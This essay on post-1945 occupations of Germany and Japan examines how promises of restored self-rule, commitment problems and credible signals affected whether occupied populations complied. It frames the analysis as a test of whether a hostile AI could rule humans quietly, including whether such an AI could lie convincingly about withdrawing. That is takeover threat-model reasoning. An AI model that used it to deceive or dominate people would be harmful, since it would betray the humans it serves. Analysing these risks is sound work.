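# Promises of restored self-rule and the acceptance of military occupation

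## Occupation, surrender and the argument about promised self-rule

Military occupation is the control of a territory by an outside power that claims no permanent sovereignty over it. It usually follows a war, when the victorious army takes over all or part of the enemy's country and governs it until a settlement hands authority back. The soldiers must rule people who were their enemies a few weeks earlier, who outnumber them, and who would mostly prefer to rule themselves. Some occupied populations have fought on for years, while others have hardly fought at all.

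Germany and Japan after the Second World War are the best-known quiet cases. Germany surrendered in May 1945, after Allied armies had overrun most of it, and the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union divided the country into four zones. Japan surrendered that August, before any invasion of its main islands, and American troops then landed unopposed. The political scientist David Edelstein's *Occupational Hazards* (2004), a comparison of military occupations since 1815, puts the force at 400,000 in the three western zones of Germany and at an initial 450,000 in Japan, which later fell. Edelstein gives these figures only as representative, because troop levels varied greatly from year to year.

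These armies faced almost no organised violence. Edelstein writes that the Americans in Japan met little resistance from the population. He is less direct about Germany, but his list of what went wrong there includes the abandoned programme for removing former Nazis from public life and doesn't mention an insurgency.

A government or high command decides to surrender and orders its forces to stop fighting, but millions of individuals then decide, more or less daily, whether to obey the occupiers. A promise of self-rule can influence either group. In Japan it may have influenced both, since the Allies published their terms in the Potsdam Declaration of July 1945, some weeks before the government surrendered.

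Germans and Japanese may have put up with foreign rule because they expected it to end. Edelstein gives this idea some support. He lists a believable guarantee of withdrawal as one of three conditions that help an occupation succeed, along with the occupied country's need for help in rebuilding and a shared fear of an outside enemy. If the expectation of withdrawal explains why people accepted occupation in 1945, a conqueror that never meant to leave should find it much harder to rule. That would hold for a human empire, and perhaps also for a hostile AI, meaning one or more AI systems with aims opposed to human interests and enough force to rule people against their will.

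### Occupation, annexation and colonial rule

A conqueror annexes a territory by making it a permanent part of its own state. A colonial power need not do this, and it may speak of preparing the inhabitants for independence, but it is willing to stay indefinitely in the meantime. Edelstein distinguishes occupation from both by what the ruler intends at the start. An occupier must intend to leave, though it need not set a date.

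A historian with access to the archives can apply that test, but it is little use to people living under foreign troops, because soldiers, decrees and curfews look the same whatever the ruler intends. Some cases stay doubtful even in hindsight. Edelstein counts American rule in the Philippines from 1898 to 1945 as an occupation, although leaders in Washington had argued fiercely over annexing the islands. He leaves out French rule in Syria and Lebanon after the First World War, despite a formal pledge of independence, because he judges that France did not take the pledge seriously. He also leaves out Germany's control of France in the Second World War, because Germany meant to keep it.

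Because of these choices, his sample mostly excludes rulers who meant to stay, so his comparison cannot show how such rulers fare. Defining occupation by what a power *claims*, as in the opening sentence above, has the advantage of including occupiers who announce that they will leave but privately have no plan to.

Under the regulations attached to *Hague Convention IV* (1907), the main treaty on the conduct of war on land, territory is occupied once it is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army", regardless of claims or intentions. That fact alone creates certain duties. The occupier must restore public order and, unless absolutely prevented, respect the laws already in force. It may not make the inhabitants swear allegiance. It holds the defeated state's land and buildings only as "administrator and usufructuary", meaning that it may use them and take their yield but must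 leave the capital intact.

These rules suit a caretaker because the governments that drafted them had in mind a war between two states that would end with a peace treaty. Until then, somebody had to collect taxes and keep order in the districts one army had taken from the other. If an advancing army acquired title to each district it took, generals would be redrawing borders before anyone had negotiated. Knut Dörmann, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), writes in his foreword to Ferraro (2012), *Occupation and Other Forms of Administration of Foreign Territory*, that the early law of occupation served mainly to preserve the ousted government's rights until the two sides agreed on the conditions for its return.

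The idea had exceptions from the beginning. European powers did not apply it to their colonial conquests, and lawyers accepted that it did not cover a war that wiped out the enemy state. This second exception made Germany's position in 1945 open to argument.

The law of occupation also sets no time limit. The International Court of Justice said so in *Legal Consequences arising from the Policies and Practices of Israel* (2024), which concerned an occupation that had lasted more than 57 years. The court repeated that occupation is a temporary response to military necessity and cannot transfer sovereignty, and added that length alone does not change an occupation's legal status. It did find Israel's continued presence unlawful, but on the grounds that Israel had annexed land and denied Palestinians self-determination. An occupied population that knows the law therefore knows that the occupier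 may not keep the country, but still has to guess whether and when it will leave.

### Four different promises

"The occupation will end" can mean at least four things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

- **Survival.** The victor will not kill, enslave or starve the population.
- **Self-rule.** The population will have a government of its own people, whether or not foreign troops remain.
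- **Withdrawal.** The foreign troops will go home.
- **Full sovereignty.** The country will regain final legal authority over its territory, including defence and foreign policy.

After 1945 these came at different times, and some places did not get all of them. The dates below draw on a paper by the Oxford scholar Adam Roberts in the volume Ferraro edited and, for the founding of the West German state and the arrangements in Japan, on Edelstein.

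| | Government of its own | Formal end of occupation | Foreign troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | By June 1946, on one legal reading | 1955 | All gone by 24 October 1955 |
| West Germany | 1949 | 5 May 1955 | American, British and French forces stayed |
| Japan | Throughout, under American direction | 28 April 1952 | American forces stayed |

Even these dates simplify how the occupations ended. Edelstein dates the end of the West German occupation to 1952, when the Western powers signed a convention giving up most of their power to intervene in the country's domestic affairs. But the four victors kept residual rights over Berlin and Germany as a whole until a 1990 treaty. Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952, but the United States kept control of the Ryukyu Islands, including Okinawa, until 1972.

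An occupation can end while foreign troops remain. The ICRC's *Occupation and international humanitarian law* states that an occupation normally ends when a local government regains the full and free exercise of sovereignty and agrees to the troops' presence. If the foreign army later retakes control without that government's consent, the law of occupation applies again. Roberts judges that the forces that remained in Japan and West Germany did not undermine either state's capacity to make its own decisions.

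East Germany was a more doubtful case. In March 1954 the Soviet government declared that it no longer supervised the East German state, but it kept its troops there. West German official publications continued to call the territory the Soviet Occupation Zone for many years. A ruler can formally hand over government while keeping real control, and outsiders may then disagree for decades about whether it kept its word.

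The lesson of 1945 depends on why Germans and Japanese accepted occupation. If they stayed quiet chiefly because they found that the victors were not going to kill them, a conqueror that intended to rule permanently could make and keep the same promise, especially if it had a use for living subjects. It could also allow a good deal of local self-rule, but it could not honestly offer full sovereignty. So the 1945 cases suggest that a permanent conqueror would face more resistance only to the extent that people stayed quiet because they expected to regain full sovereignty.

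### Compliance and acceptance

Compliance means obeying an occupier and not resisting, for whatever reason. Acceptance is compliance by people who think the occupation is tolerable or justified, not merely impossible to resist.

Denmark in 1940 is an example of compliance with occupation. Roberts notes that the Danes put up only minimal military resistance to the German invasion, and that for a time Germany controlled the country partly through Danish authorities. The Danes could not have defeated Germany, so their compliance is not evidence that they thought German rule was justified.

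West Berlin a few years later comes much closer to acceptance. John McCloy, the senior American official in West Germany from 1949 to 1952, recalled that Americans "could do no wrong" in Berlin, while people elsewhere in the American zone were apt to criticise them. He put the difference down to fear of the Soviet Union, which surrounded the city. Berliners wanted the troops there. (They wanted them to *stay*, which is awkward for the view that a promise to leave is what makes foreign soldiers bearable.)

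The Hague rules allow for the same distinction. An occupier may govern, but it may not force inhabitants to swear loyalty. *Military Government as a System of Rule* uses the terms of political theory to make this point, saying the regulations recognise that a military government exercises authority but do not treat it as legitimate.

Compliance and acceptance can be hard to tell apart from the outside, since both produce quiet streets. A low count of attacks on soldiers is good evidence that people are complying, but not that they accept the occupation. A promise of self-rule could produce either compliance or acceptance. It might persuade some people that the occupier's purposes are decent. Others might still think the occupation is an outrage but decide that it is not worth dying to shorten something that will end in a few years.

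### The argument, step by step

With those terms in place, the argument from 1945 to a hostile AI has six premises.

1. The victors promised the Germans and the Japanese a return to self-rule.
2. The Germans and the Japanese believed the promise.
3. Their belief reduced resistance.
4. Populations without such a belief resist enough to matter.
5. An occupier that means to stay cannot make the promise believable.
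6. Such an occupier cannot manage without it.

The conclusion is that a hostile AI that meant to stay could not hold a human population quietly. The word "quietly" limits the claim considerably, because conquerors have held territory against constant resistance, though with losses. The six premises don't rule out an AI doing the same.

The first four premises are historical, but some are harder to check than others. Declarations and directives record what the Allies promised. Finding out what ordinary people believed takes opinion surveys, diaries and police reports from countries where speaking freely had recently been dangerous. Establishing whether the belief caused the quiet is harder still, because hunger, exhaustion, the scale of the defeat and the presence of several hundred thousand soldiers also discouraged resistance. Testing the claim about populations without such a belief requires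 evidence from other places and a standard for "enough to matter". A reasonable standard is that resistance matters when it makes the ruler lose more than it gains by holding the territory, or ties down forces that the ruler needs elsewhere.

The last two premises are theoretical, since they apply to any ruler with certain aims, including rulers that have never existed. The first is that a permanent conqueror cannot make the promise believable. It rests on what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because both sides know that one of them will gain by breaking it later. The second is that such a conqueror cannot manage without the promise. Whether that is true depends on what the conqueror needs from people and how else it can control them. A human army of occupation needs local clerks, railwaymen and policemen. It also has to worry about residual capacity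 to resist, the harm that a beaten population could still do if it chose to fight on. The records of 1945 cannot settle how far either constraint would bind an AI.

The argument fails if either of its theoretical premises is false, even if all its historical premises are true. If a hostile AI could lie convincingly about leaving, it could keep the population quiet as the Allies did, with a promise of restored self-rule. If it did not need the promise, it would not matter whether anyone believed it.

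The conclusion could also be right even if promises of self-rule did little in 1945. Something else may have kept the peace, such as food shipments or a common enemy that the population feared more than the occupier, and a hostile AI might be unable to rule quietly because it lacked that.

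## What makes a promise to withdraw believable

An occupier usually promises to leave when it most wants the inhabitants' cooperation. When the time comes to leave, years later, it may want the territory more and need their goodwill less. The inhabitants can foresee this from the start, so even if they think the commanding general is honest, they may doubt that he, or whoever holds his job by then, will act against his own country's interests.

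The political scientist James Fearon gave the best-known account of this commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which tries to explain why states led by rational people ever fight. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in. Suppose two states claim a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and each would suffer losses of 20 in a war, whoever won. Each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 30.

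Fearon finds two convincing reasons why opposing sides may fail to agree on a bargain. First, leaders know more than their opponents do about their own strength and resolve, and they can gain by misrepresenting both. Second, some bargains fail because at least one side "would have an incentive to renege on the terms". He finds a third reason, that some things cannot be divided, weaker.

Occupied people don't know whether the occupier means to leave, and an occupier that means to stay has good reason to pretend otherwise. Even one that sincerely means to leave may change its mind five years later, so proof that it is sincere in the first year doesn't show what it will want in the fifth.

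Within a country, people get around this problem with contracts. A bank lends money to a stranger because a court will make him repay. An essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, IGCC (2025), traces the bargaining view of war to the economist Ronald Coase's conditions for efficient bargaining, one of which is a legal framework that makes people liable for what they do. The only such framework occupied people have is run by the occupier.

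Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about bargaining and nuclear strategy, described a version of this problem involving two people in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to release his victim, who promises not to go to the police. Both would gain from the deal, but the victim will have no reason to keep his word once he is free, so the kidnapper is afraid to let him go. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then ruin him if he talked, which gives the victim a reason to stay silent after his release.

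An occupier that promises to withdraw is like Schelling's kidnap victim, since it is the one asking for trust. To be believed, it would have to give the population some hold over it, which is an odd thing for a conqueror to do. The occupier's strength makes the problem worse, because a ruler whom nobody can punish has no obvious way to commit itself to leaving.

### Surrender as a trade

Beaten countries usually have something left to bargain with. Paul Kecskemeti, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, which studied war for the US Air Force, argued this in *Strategic Surrender* (1958), a study of the French, Italian, German and Japanese surrenders of the Second World War. According to Amrine (1958), a review with the same title, Kecskemeti treats surrender as an agreement "to dispense with a last round of fighting". The loser still has some organised forces and could inflict losses on the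 victor in the final battles. If it gives up resisting, both sides save lives, and because the victor benefits too, the loser can ask for something in return.

Even Germany got something this way, although Kecskemeti counts its surrender as the only truly unconditional one of the four. After Hitler's death, Admiral Karl Dönitz led a caretaker government for a few weeks. German forces kept fighting the Soviet army in the east while surrendering readily to the British and Americans in the west. According to figures Amrine quotes from the book, between 2.5 and 3 million German soldiers and civilians escaped the Soviet advance in that time.

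A loser that surrenders offers the victor a working society as well as sparing it a last battle. Phillips, in *More About Strategic Surrender*, a letter to the magazine that had published the review, quotes Kecskemeti's argument that a country wrecked by nuclear war could not surrender in the ordinary sense because it could not give the victor control over "a society that is a going concern". A conqueror that wants working railways and tax offices gets them more easily by agreement than by fighting through every town.

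Kecskemeti wrote about governments and armies, but his reasoning also applies, though less precisely, to civilians after their own army has disbanded. They have trained men and hidden rifles, and they can go on strike, hide fugitives or deliberately lose paperwork. If they comply, they give up using these means of resistance, and the question is what they need in return.

Shoji, in *Japanese Termination of the Pacific War*, quotes Kecskemeti's remark that a loser may quit because he thinks his core values will be safe "even if the winner has his way completely and permanently". A promise to preserve those values might therefore be enough without a promise to withdraw, except for people who count national independence among them.

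Whatever the terms, the loser disarms in the first weeks, while the victor keeps its side of the bargain over the following years. France's surrender in 1940 shows the danger. Amrine reports Kecskemeti's judgement that the French kept partial sovereignty by surrendering on conditions. *Concluding a War*, a critical review of Kecskemeti's book, replies that Marshal Pétain's capitulation was in effect total defeat, and that only the eventual Allied victory saved France from the consequences. The review has the stronger case, because the French could protect only what they could physically keep from Germany. The armistice left southern France unoccupied, but German troops marched in during November 1942, and the small army that the armistice allowed could not stop them. France had also kept its fleet, and the crews sank the ships at Toulon when the Germans tried to seize them.

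*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) examines bargains in which what people divide today also affects their strength in the next negotiation. Weapons are one example, because a population that hands in its rifles in exchange for a promise also gives up some of its power to insist that the occupier keep that promise.

### When the occupier leaves

Simple arithmetic shows how this can go wrong. Let V be what the occupier gains by staying rather than leaving, H the cost of holding on, and R the penalty for breaking its promise. A self-interested occupier leaves when

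**H + R > V**

Edelstein divides the costs of continuing an occupation into direct and indirect. Direct costs include the money spent on troops and administrators and the lives lost to resistance. Indirect costs include whatever else the occupier could have done with its forces, and any rivalry that the occupation provokes, as the American presence in the Philippines did with Japan. An occupier that breaks its promise to withdraw might also anger its own voters or lose allies who no longer trust its word.

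Take V = 10, H = 8 and R = 3, in arbitrary units. Staying costs H + R = 11 and brings in 10, so the occupier leaves. Suppose the population believes the promise, hands in its weapons and goes back to work, and H falls to 2. Staying now costs only 5, so the occupier stays. The population's compliance has removed the occupier's reason to keep the promise, even though the occupier may have been sincere when H was 8.

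A population that foresees this will hesitate to disarm. Both sides may then suffer through a guerrilla war, when both might have preferred a quiet occupation that ended on time.

Any one of three changes would make the bargain work in this example. The population could keep enough capacity to resist to hold H above 7. Outsiders or the occupier's own citizens could raise the penalty for breaking the promise above 8. Or the gain from staying could fall below 5.

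For some occupiers, a fall in V may be the most likely of these changes. Peace may make the occupied country prosperous and friendly, and such a country can be worth more as an ally than as a possession. In that case compliance lowers V as well as H. If V drops to 4 while H drops to 2, the occupier still leaves, because 5 is more than 4. Edelstein observes that powers which have ruled out annexation should want to end a costly occupation, because the best result for them is a stable country they no longer have to pay to hold. The commitment problem is therefore serious for an occupier that wants the territory, its labour or its resources, but mild for one that mainly wants the country to stop being a threat.

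### When the population complies

The population has to compare waiting with fighting. Let S be the value of self-rule and q the probability, in people's minds, that the occupier will keep its promise. They expect to wait T years. People usually value a future benefit less than an immediate one, so each year of waiting multiplies the value by a discount factor δ, a little below 1. Resistance has a chance r of winning self-rule and a cost k in deaths, reprisals and hunger, measured in the same units as S. People comply when

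**q·δ^T·S ≥ r·S − k**

The left side is the value of waiting and the right side is the value of resisting. If S = 100, δ = 0.95 and T = 7 years, about as long as the occupation of Japan lasted, discounting reduces the value of a promise that is certain to be kept from 100 to about 70. The table gives three cases.

| | r | k | Value of resisting | q | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
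| Crushed population | 0.05 | 30 | −25 | 0 | 0 | Complies |
| Population able to fight, believes the promise | 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 0.56 | 39 | Complies |
| Population able to fight, doubts the promise | 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 0.3 | 21 | Resists |

The crushed population complies even though it believes nothing the occupier says. Resistance would mean a loss of 30 for a one-in-twenty chance at something worth 100, so the population would comply with or without a promise. In this model, belief matters only when resistance looks worthwhile apart from the promise, which means the chance of success times the value of winning (r·S) is greater than the loss from resisting (k). To judge whether a promise kept a population quiet, an observer would need to know how people rated their chances of winning.

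A population that is able to fight accepts occupation only if it believes the chance of the promised withdrawal (q) is above about 0.43. The length of the wait also matters. At q = 0.56, people would accept an occupation of about twelve years before resistance became the better choice, and even if they were certain of the withdrawal, they would accept only about 23 years. A promise to leave "eventually" is therefore worth much less than a promise to leave soon, even if people find the two equally believable.

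The two inequalities also interact, because disarming the population makes it easier for the occupier to hold on and lowers r for the population. Once people have disarmed, they may comply whether or not they still believe the promise, and the occupier may stay whether or not it once meant to leave. The promise therefore matters most between the surrender of the army and the disarming of the population. If people believe the occupier during those few months, it might not need to be believed afterwards.

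This model leaves out a great deal because it treats a population as one person with one opinion. Fearon makes the same simplification about states and says that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject. For an occupied population, the simplification can make resistance look more or less likely than it is. Someone who joins the resistance bears the risk personally but adds almost nothing to the chance of winning, so he may stay at home even when everybody would gain if everybody fought. But a resistance movement doesn't need a majority. In a country of 70 million people, one person in a thousand makes a force of 70,000, and Edelstein warns that a small nationalist minority can be enough to raise an occupier's losses to an unacceptable level.

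An average can also hide the people most likely to resist. An average belief of 0.56 might mean that everyone thinks the promise slightly more likely than not to be kept, or that 56 per cent are certain it will be kept and 44 per cent are certain it is a lie. By the arithmetic above, everyone complies in the first case, but nearly half the population wants to fight in the second.

The model leaves out anger and honour too. Some people fight because soldiers killed a brother, or because they could not live with having submitted, and they may fight with no hope of winning. A low r does not deter them, and a believable promise may not either. The model also leaves out how the occupier behaves during the occupation, although seven years are easier to endure with decent rations than with looting.

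Finally, the results are sensitive to seemingly minor assumptions. The right side of the inequality treats victory as immediate, but wars of resistance can take years. If resistance would also need seven years to succeed, its value falls from 30 to about 15, and the doubting population in the last row of the table complies. The inequality also assumes that people who resist lose whatever the occupier promised. If the occupier would leave on the same date regardless, they could fight and still get what was promised. The model can therefore show which beliefs matter and whether each favors compliance or resistance, but it is not suitable for predicting an uprising.

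### How an act changes belief

People revise their opinion of the occupier as they watch what it does. Suppose they think that 30 out of 100 occupiers in this position would be sincere, so q begins at 0.3. The occupier then does something that 90 per cent of sincere occupiers would do but only 30 per cent of insincere ones. Out of 100 occupiers, 27 sincere and 21 insincere ones would take this step, so q rises to 27/48, or about 0.56. In the example above, this one act is enough to move the population from resisting to complying.

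If insincere occupiers can copy the act freely, people learn nothing from it. Suppose 90 per cent of them take the step as well. Then 63 insincere occupiers take it alongside the 27 sincere ones, and belief that an occupier is sincere stays at 0.3. Bare declarations can be copied this way, so repeating them adds little. Edelstein cites a count showing that Britain declared its intention to leave Egypt nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907, but British troops did not fully leave until 1954.

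An occupier can also lose belief by leaving out a gesture that people have come to expect. In the same example, 3 sincere occupiers and 49 insincere ones fail to take the step, so belief in an occupier's sincerity falls from 0.3 to about 0.06 when it doesn't take the step.

A second act with the same odds would raise belief from 0.56 to 0.79, but only if the insincere occupiers who copied the first act were no more likely than other insincere occupiers to copy the second. A patient deceiver who had copied one act would probably copy another, so the increase would probably be smaller. Nobody has a register of sincere and insincere occupiers, so people must also guess how many liars would copy a given act. A clever occupier would look for acts that people wrongly think a liar would not perform.

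A costly signal, in the strict sense, is an act that is too great a burden for an insincere party to imitate, and the burden has to fall mainly on the insincere. A lavish ceremony costs both kinds of occupier the same, so a rich one can stage it whatever it intends. Giving rifles to a local police force carries little risk for an occupier that will be gone in two years, but one that plans to stay for fifty may have to face those rifles. Arming the police is evidence of the occupier's present intention, and it also raises H, which gives a sincere occupier a reason not to change its mind. A signal that doesn't change H, R or V can only show what the occupier intends today.

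### Edelstein's four signals

Edelstein considers four ways an occupier might convince people that it will withdraw, and he objects to all of them, some more strongly than others.

The most obvious way to make a promise to withdraw believable is to set a deadline. Edelstein objects that deadlines are usually either unbelievable or harmful. An occupier in firm control of a country may face no penalty for missing its own date, except perhaps from voters at home. If people do believe the date, groups that dislike the occupier's plans can wait for it. Under the Dayton agreement of 1995, a multinational force was to leave Bosnia twelve months after it arrived. Edelstein quotes the analyst Jane Sharp, who wrote that this timetable discouraged reconciliation and led the former enemies to prepare for the next battle.

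The harm in that example falls on an occupier that wants to change a country before leaving it. An occupier that wanted only quiet would get it from a believable deadline, at least until the date arrived, because opponents who are waiting for it to leave are not fighting. An occupier that secretly meant to stay would have no reason to worry about what its opponents planned to do after the deadline, so its only difficulty would be getting people to believe the date.

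An occupier can also rule indirectly, through local officials, as the Western powers did in Austria and the Americans did in Japan. Seeing their own countrymen in office may make the inhabitants more confident that they will eventually run the country. Edelstein objects that the officials may look like puppets. The Marine colonel Smedley Butler described an election in Haiti, which the United States occupied from 1915 to 1934, in which the organisers found 400 people willing to vote for their candidate, announced the opening of the polls five minutes beforehand and closed them when those 400 had voted.

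Edelstein also sees advantages in direct rule. The occupier does not have to rely on officials of doubtful loyalty, and it can show that it takes responsibility for rebuilding the country. The Americans ruled their zone of Germany directly and also had some success in winning people over, so he concludes that the choice between direct and indirect rule is not critical to credibility.

Governing through local officials does little to show that an occupier plans to leave, because indirect rule is cheap and just as useful to an occupier that means to stay. Britain governed Egypt through Egyptian rulers, and tightened its control when a more nationalist one, Abbas II, came to the throne in 1892. In Japan, the Americans relied on existing institutions largely because they did not know the language or the culture. They would have needed Japanese officials whatever they intended, so employing them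 was weak evidence of a plan to leave.

Edelstein prefers contingent withdrawal, in which the occupier hands back authority in stages, each dependent on the population's cooperation. The Allies did this in Italy after its surrender in 1943. As their armies moved north, they returned districts in the south to Italian administration, provided that Italians helped remove Fascists from public life and did not resist the advancing troops. Italians further north could see this before the Allies reached them. General Julius Holmes, a liaison officer between the Allied headquarters and the military government, saw "political capital" in showing the world that the Allies kept military government only where operations required it.

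This method addresses several weaknesses. It gives people frequent evidence, so they need not stake everything on one promise about the distant future. Unlike a fixed date, it makes the reward depend on compliance, as the population's inequality assumes. It can also restore some of the resistance that disarmament removed. Suppose a restored local government, with its own police and a population used to obeying it, would be so hard to push aside that H rose from 2 back to 8. An occupier with V = 10 and R = 3 would then do better to finish leaving than to reverse course.

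Edelstein objects that contingent withdrawal needs trust on both sides immediately after a war, when there is very little. The occupier must believe that the population will keep cooperating once it has more power, and the population must believe that the next stage of withdrawal will follow. The occupier also has to keep enough control to protect its own aims. In both Germany and Japan, the United States kept control of military and foreign policy while returning other powers, so it retained the powers that would have mattered most if it had decided not to withdraw.

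Another weakness of conditional promises is that the occupier decides whether the population has cooperated enough. Evelyn Baring, who ran Egypt for Britain, wrote in 1886 that withdrawal might be possible at some future time but that the country was "not civilised enough to walk by itself". An occupier can always claim that such a vague condition has not been met. A conditional promise is most convincing when the conditions are clear enough for the inhabitants to see for themselves whether they have met them.

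The last of the four signals is to share the occupation with other countries. Edelstein thinks the stronger argument for sharing is that it makes a promise to withdraw more credible. An occupier that depends on partners may be unable to stay after they leave, and a group of countries is unlikely to be building an empire together. After the First World War, the French leader Georges Clemenceau insisted on a multinational occupation of the Rhineland, in western Germany, to reassure Germans and others that France was not expanding its territory. Supporters of sharing often say that it also makes an occupation legitimate, but Edelstein thinks they exaggerate, because people judge an occupation mainly by whether it brings security and improves their lives.

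The Rhineland also illustrates Edelstein's objection that occupying partners disagree. France wanted to prevent a new German threat and for a time supported independence for the region. Britain worried about French ambitions as much as German ones, and the Americans mostly wanted to go home. The occupation was supposed to last fifteen years, but the Americans left in 1923, the British at the end of 1929 and the last French troops in June 1930. Edelstein counts the occupation as a failure because it did little for long-term security. But it is rather encouraging evidence that a shared occupation will end, since the foreign troops left ahead of schedule.

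His other objection, that a very powerful state can ignore its partners and stay without them, is harder to answer. Partners make a promise believable only if the occupier needs their troops or money, or fears what they would do if it broke its word. In the terms used above, they have to raise H or R, and a coalition of one strong state and several dependent ones raises neither.

Edelstein judges that only six of the 24 occupiers he studied signaled their intentions credibly, most often by sharing the occupation or handing back power in stages. One difficulty is that a great power may care more about its rivals than about the country it occupies. In southern Korea after 1945, American officials were so intent on containing the Soviet Union that they backed anti-communist groups with little regard for how many Koreans supported them. The government that took over in 1948 was Korean, as promised,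 but people under occupation also want to know whether their next government will be free to disagree with the occupier. Edelstein argues that even a democratic great power is unlikely to tolerate an elected leader who threatens its interests.

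## What the Allies promised Japan

On 26 July 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and China issued terms for Japan to end the war. They did so from Potsdam, outside Berlin, where Truman and Churchill had been meeting Stalin. The Soviet Union was still neutral in the Pacific and did not sign. The State Department's *Proclamation by the Heads of Governments* (1945) gives the full text of the Potsdam Declaration, which has thirteen short articles that mix promises with threats. Truman signed for the other two leaders, with Churchill's authority and Chiang Kai-shek's agreement by telegram.

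### The terms of July 1945

In Article 12, the Allies promised to withdraw their occupying forces from Japan once they had achieved their objectives and the Japanese had freely chosen a "peacefully inclined and responsible government". Other articles list these objectives, which were to end the influence of the militarists who had led Japan into the war, disarm its forces, punish war criminals, and establish free speech and other basic rights. Under Article 7 the occupation would last until there was "convincing proof" that Japan could no longer make war.

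The Allies set no date for ending the occupation, and they named nobody but themselves to decide when Japan had met the conditions. Japan could demonstrate that it had disarmed, since anyone can count warships. But "peacefully inclined" is nearly as vague as Baring's complaint that Egypt was not civilised enough to walk by itself, and an occupier that wanted to stay could have used it to justify staying.

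Article 12 also constrained the Allies. They could not satisfy it by installing a puppet government and leaving, because it made a freely chosen government a condition of withdrawal. Staying on after disarming Japan and holding free elections would not have satisfied it either.

Article 10 of the Potsdam Declaration stated plainly that the Allies did not intend to enslave the Japanese "as a race" or to destroy Japan as a nation. The declaration also promised that disarmed soldiers could go home to "peaceful and productive lives" and that Japan could keep enough industry to support its economy and pay reparations.

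The Allies promised least about full sovereignty. Article 8 of the Potsdam Declaration limited Japan's sovereignty to the four main islands and any smaller ones the Allies chose. This implies Japan would be sovereign there, but no article specifies when it would regain control of its defence and foreign policy.

In Article 13 of the Potsdam Declaration, the Allies demanded the unconditional surrender of "all the Japanese armed forces" and warned that the alternative was "prompt and utter destruction". The atomic bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki eleven and fourteen days later. Japan's leaders had to weigh the promises and the threat together, so it is hard to attribute their decision to surrender to either alone.

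The declaration doesn't mention the emperor. The draft that reached Truman had promised to keep him, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents. John McCloy, then a senior official in the War Department, had warned in June that people who knew Japan best saw very little chance of acceptance without such a promise. Others feared that it would look like an invitation to bargain. Cordell Hull, a former secretary of state, objected to the passage, and James Byrnes, who now held the post, was already inclined to drop it. American officials argued at length over the throne, but they seem to have had no such difficulty with the promise to withdraw.

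### The exchange of notes

Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki told reporters that Japan could only ignore the declaration. In private, his foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, described the policy as "careful study". Most of the leaders hoped that the Soviet Union would mediate, but early on 9 August they learned that it had declared war on Japan.

That morning the six men who directed the war met in Tokyo. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946) reconstructs the meeting from interviews with several of those present, and describes an even split. Suzuki, Togo and the navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, would accept the declaration provided that it did not alter the emperor's legal position. The army minister, Korechika Anami, and the two chiefs of staff, Yoshijiro Umezu and Soemu Toyoda, wanted more. They asked that Japan disarm its own troops, that Japan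 try its own war criminals, and that the Allies not occupy the country at all. (The National Security Archive attributes the longer list to the council as a whole, but the National WWII Museum also describes a split of three against three.)

Anami's group was trying to prevent an occupation, so a guarantee that the occupation would end did not meet its objection. If the army disarmed itself, with no foreign inspectors in the country, it might hope to recover. In July, Allied intelligence had estimated that the Japanese army could accept a surrender only if the terms left room for a military revival. Japan still had about two and a half million equipped troops in the home islands, which gave the army bargaining power.

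The full cabinet could not agree either. Nine ministers favoured acceptance, three wanted the extra conditions, and three took positions in between. Suzuki then asked Emperor Hirohito to decide, and in the early hours of 10 August he sided with Togo. Suzuki's chief secretary told the United States Strategic Bombing Survey that Hirohito had said continuing the war would mean "the destruction of the whole nation". But the historian Herbert Bix, quoted by the National Security Archive, believes that Hirohito chiefly wanted to preserve a politically powerful throne and remain on it.

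The note sent that morning accepted the declaration on the single understanding that it did not include "any demand which prejudices the prerogatives of His Majesty as a Sovereign Ruler". This went further than Togo had intended. Kiichiro Hiranuma, an extreme nationalist who presided over the Privy Council, had persuaded the meeting to protect the emperor's supposedly divine powers as well as his position. The note contained no request about the length of the occupation or its end date.

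Byrnes replied the next day. He wrote that the emperor and the government would be "subject to" an Allied Supreme Commander from the moment of surrender. The "ultimate form of government" would be decided by the freely expressed will of the Japanese people, and Allied forces would remain until they had achieved the purposes set out at Potsdam. ibiblio's *Surrender of Japan* reprints his letter and the rest of the correspondence.

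Byrnes neither promised to keep the emperor nor refused to. He answered the question about the monarchy with the phrase about the people's will from Article 12, where it described the government that had to be in place before the troops would leave. He also reworded the withdrawal clause. In July the Allies had said they would leave as soon as they had met their objectives, and in August Byrnes wrote that they would stay until they had. The condition was the same, but the new wording was less inviting.

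The Japanese leaders disagreed about what "subject to" meant. Foreign Ministry officials chose a mild translation, while the army preferred a harsh one. Toyoda objected that the people regarded the emperor as a living god and would not readily accept wording that placed him under a foreign general. He and Umezu told Hirohito that acceptance would turn Japan into virtually a "slave nation", although the Allies had expressly denied that intention in July. Hirohito told them they were jumping to conclusions.

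Suzuki saw in the reply a "dim hope in the dark" of preserving the emperor. His hope had some basis, since a free vote in 1945 might well have gone in the emperor's favour. On 13 August thirteen ministers supported acceptance and three opposed it. Anami still wanted the four conditions, including no occupation, and argued that Japan had "some power to fight". Hirohito again decided for acceptance on 14 August. That night a group of army officers tried to seize the palace and stop the surrender, but failed.

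For the leaders, then, the decisive argument was about the throne. Half of the inner council objected to foreign troops arriving, but nobody in these accounts asked when the troops would leave or who would decide that Japan had met the conditions. Some ministers may have let Article 12 pass without comment because it already gave them what they wanted, but their silence is not good evidence that they would have fought on without it.

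### What ordinary Japanese heard

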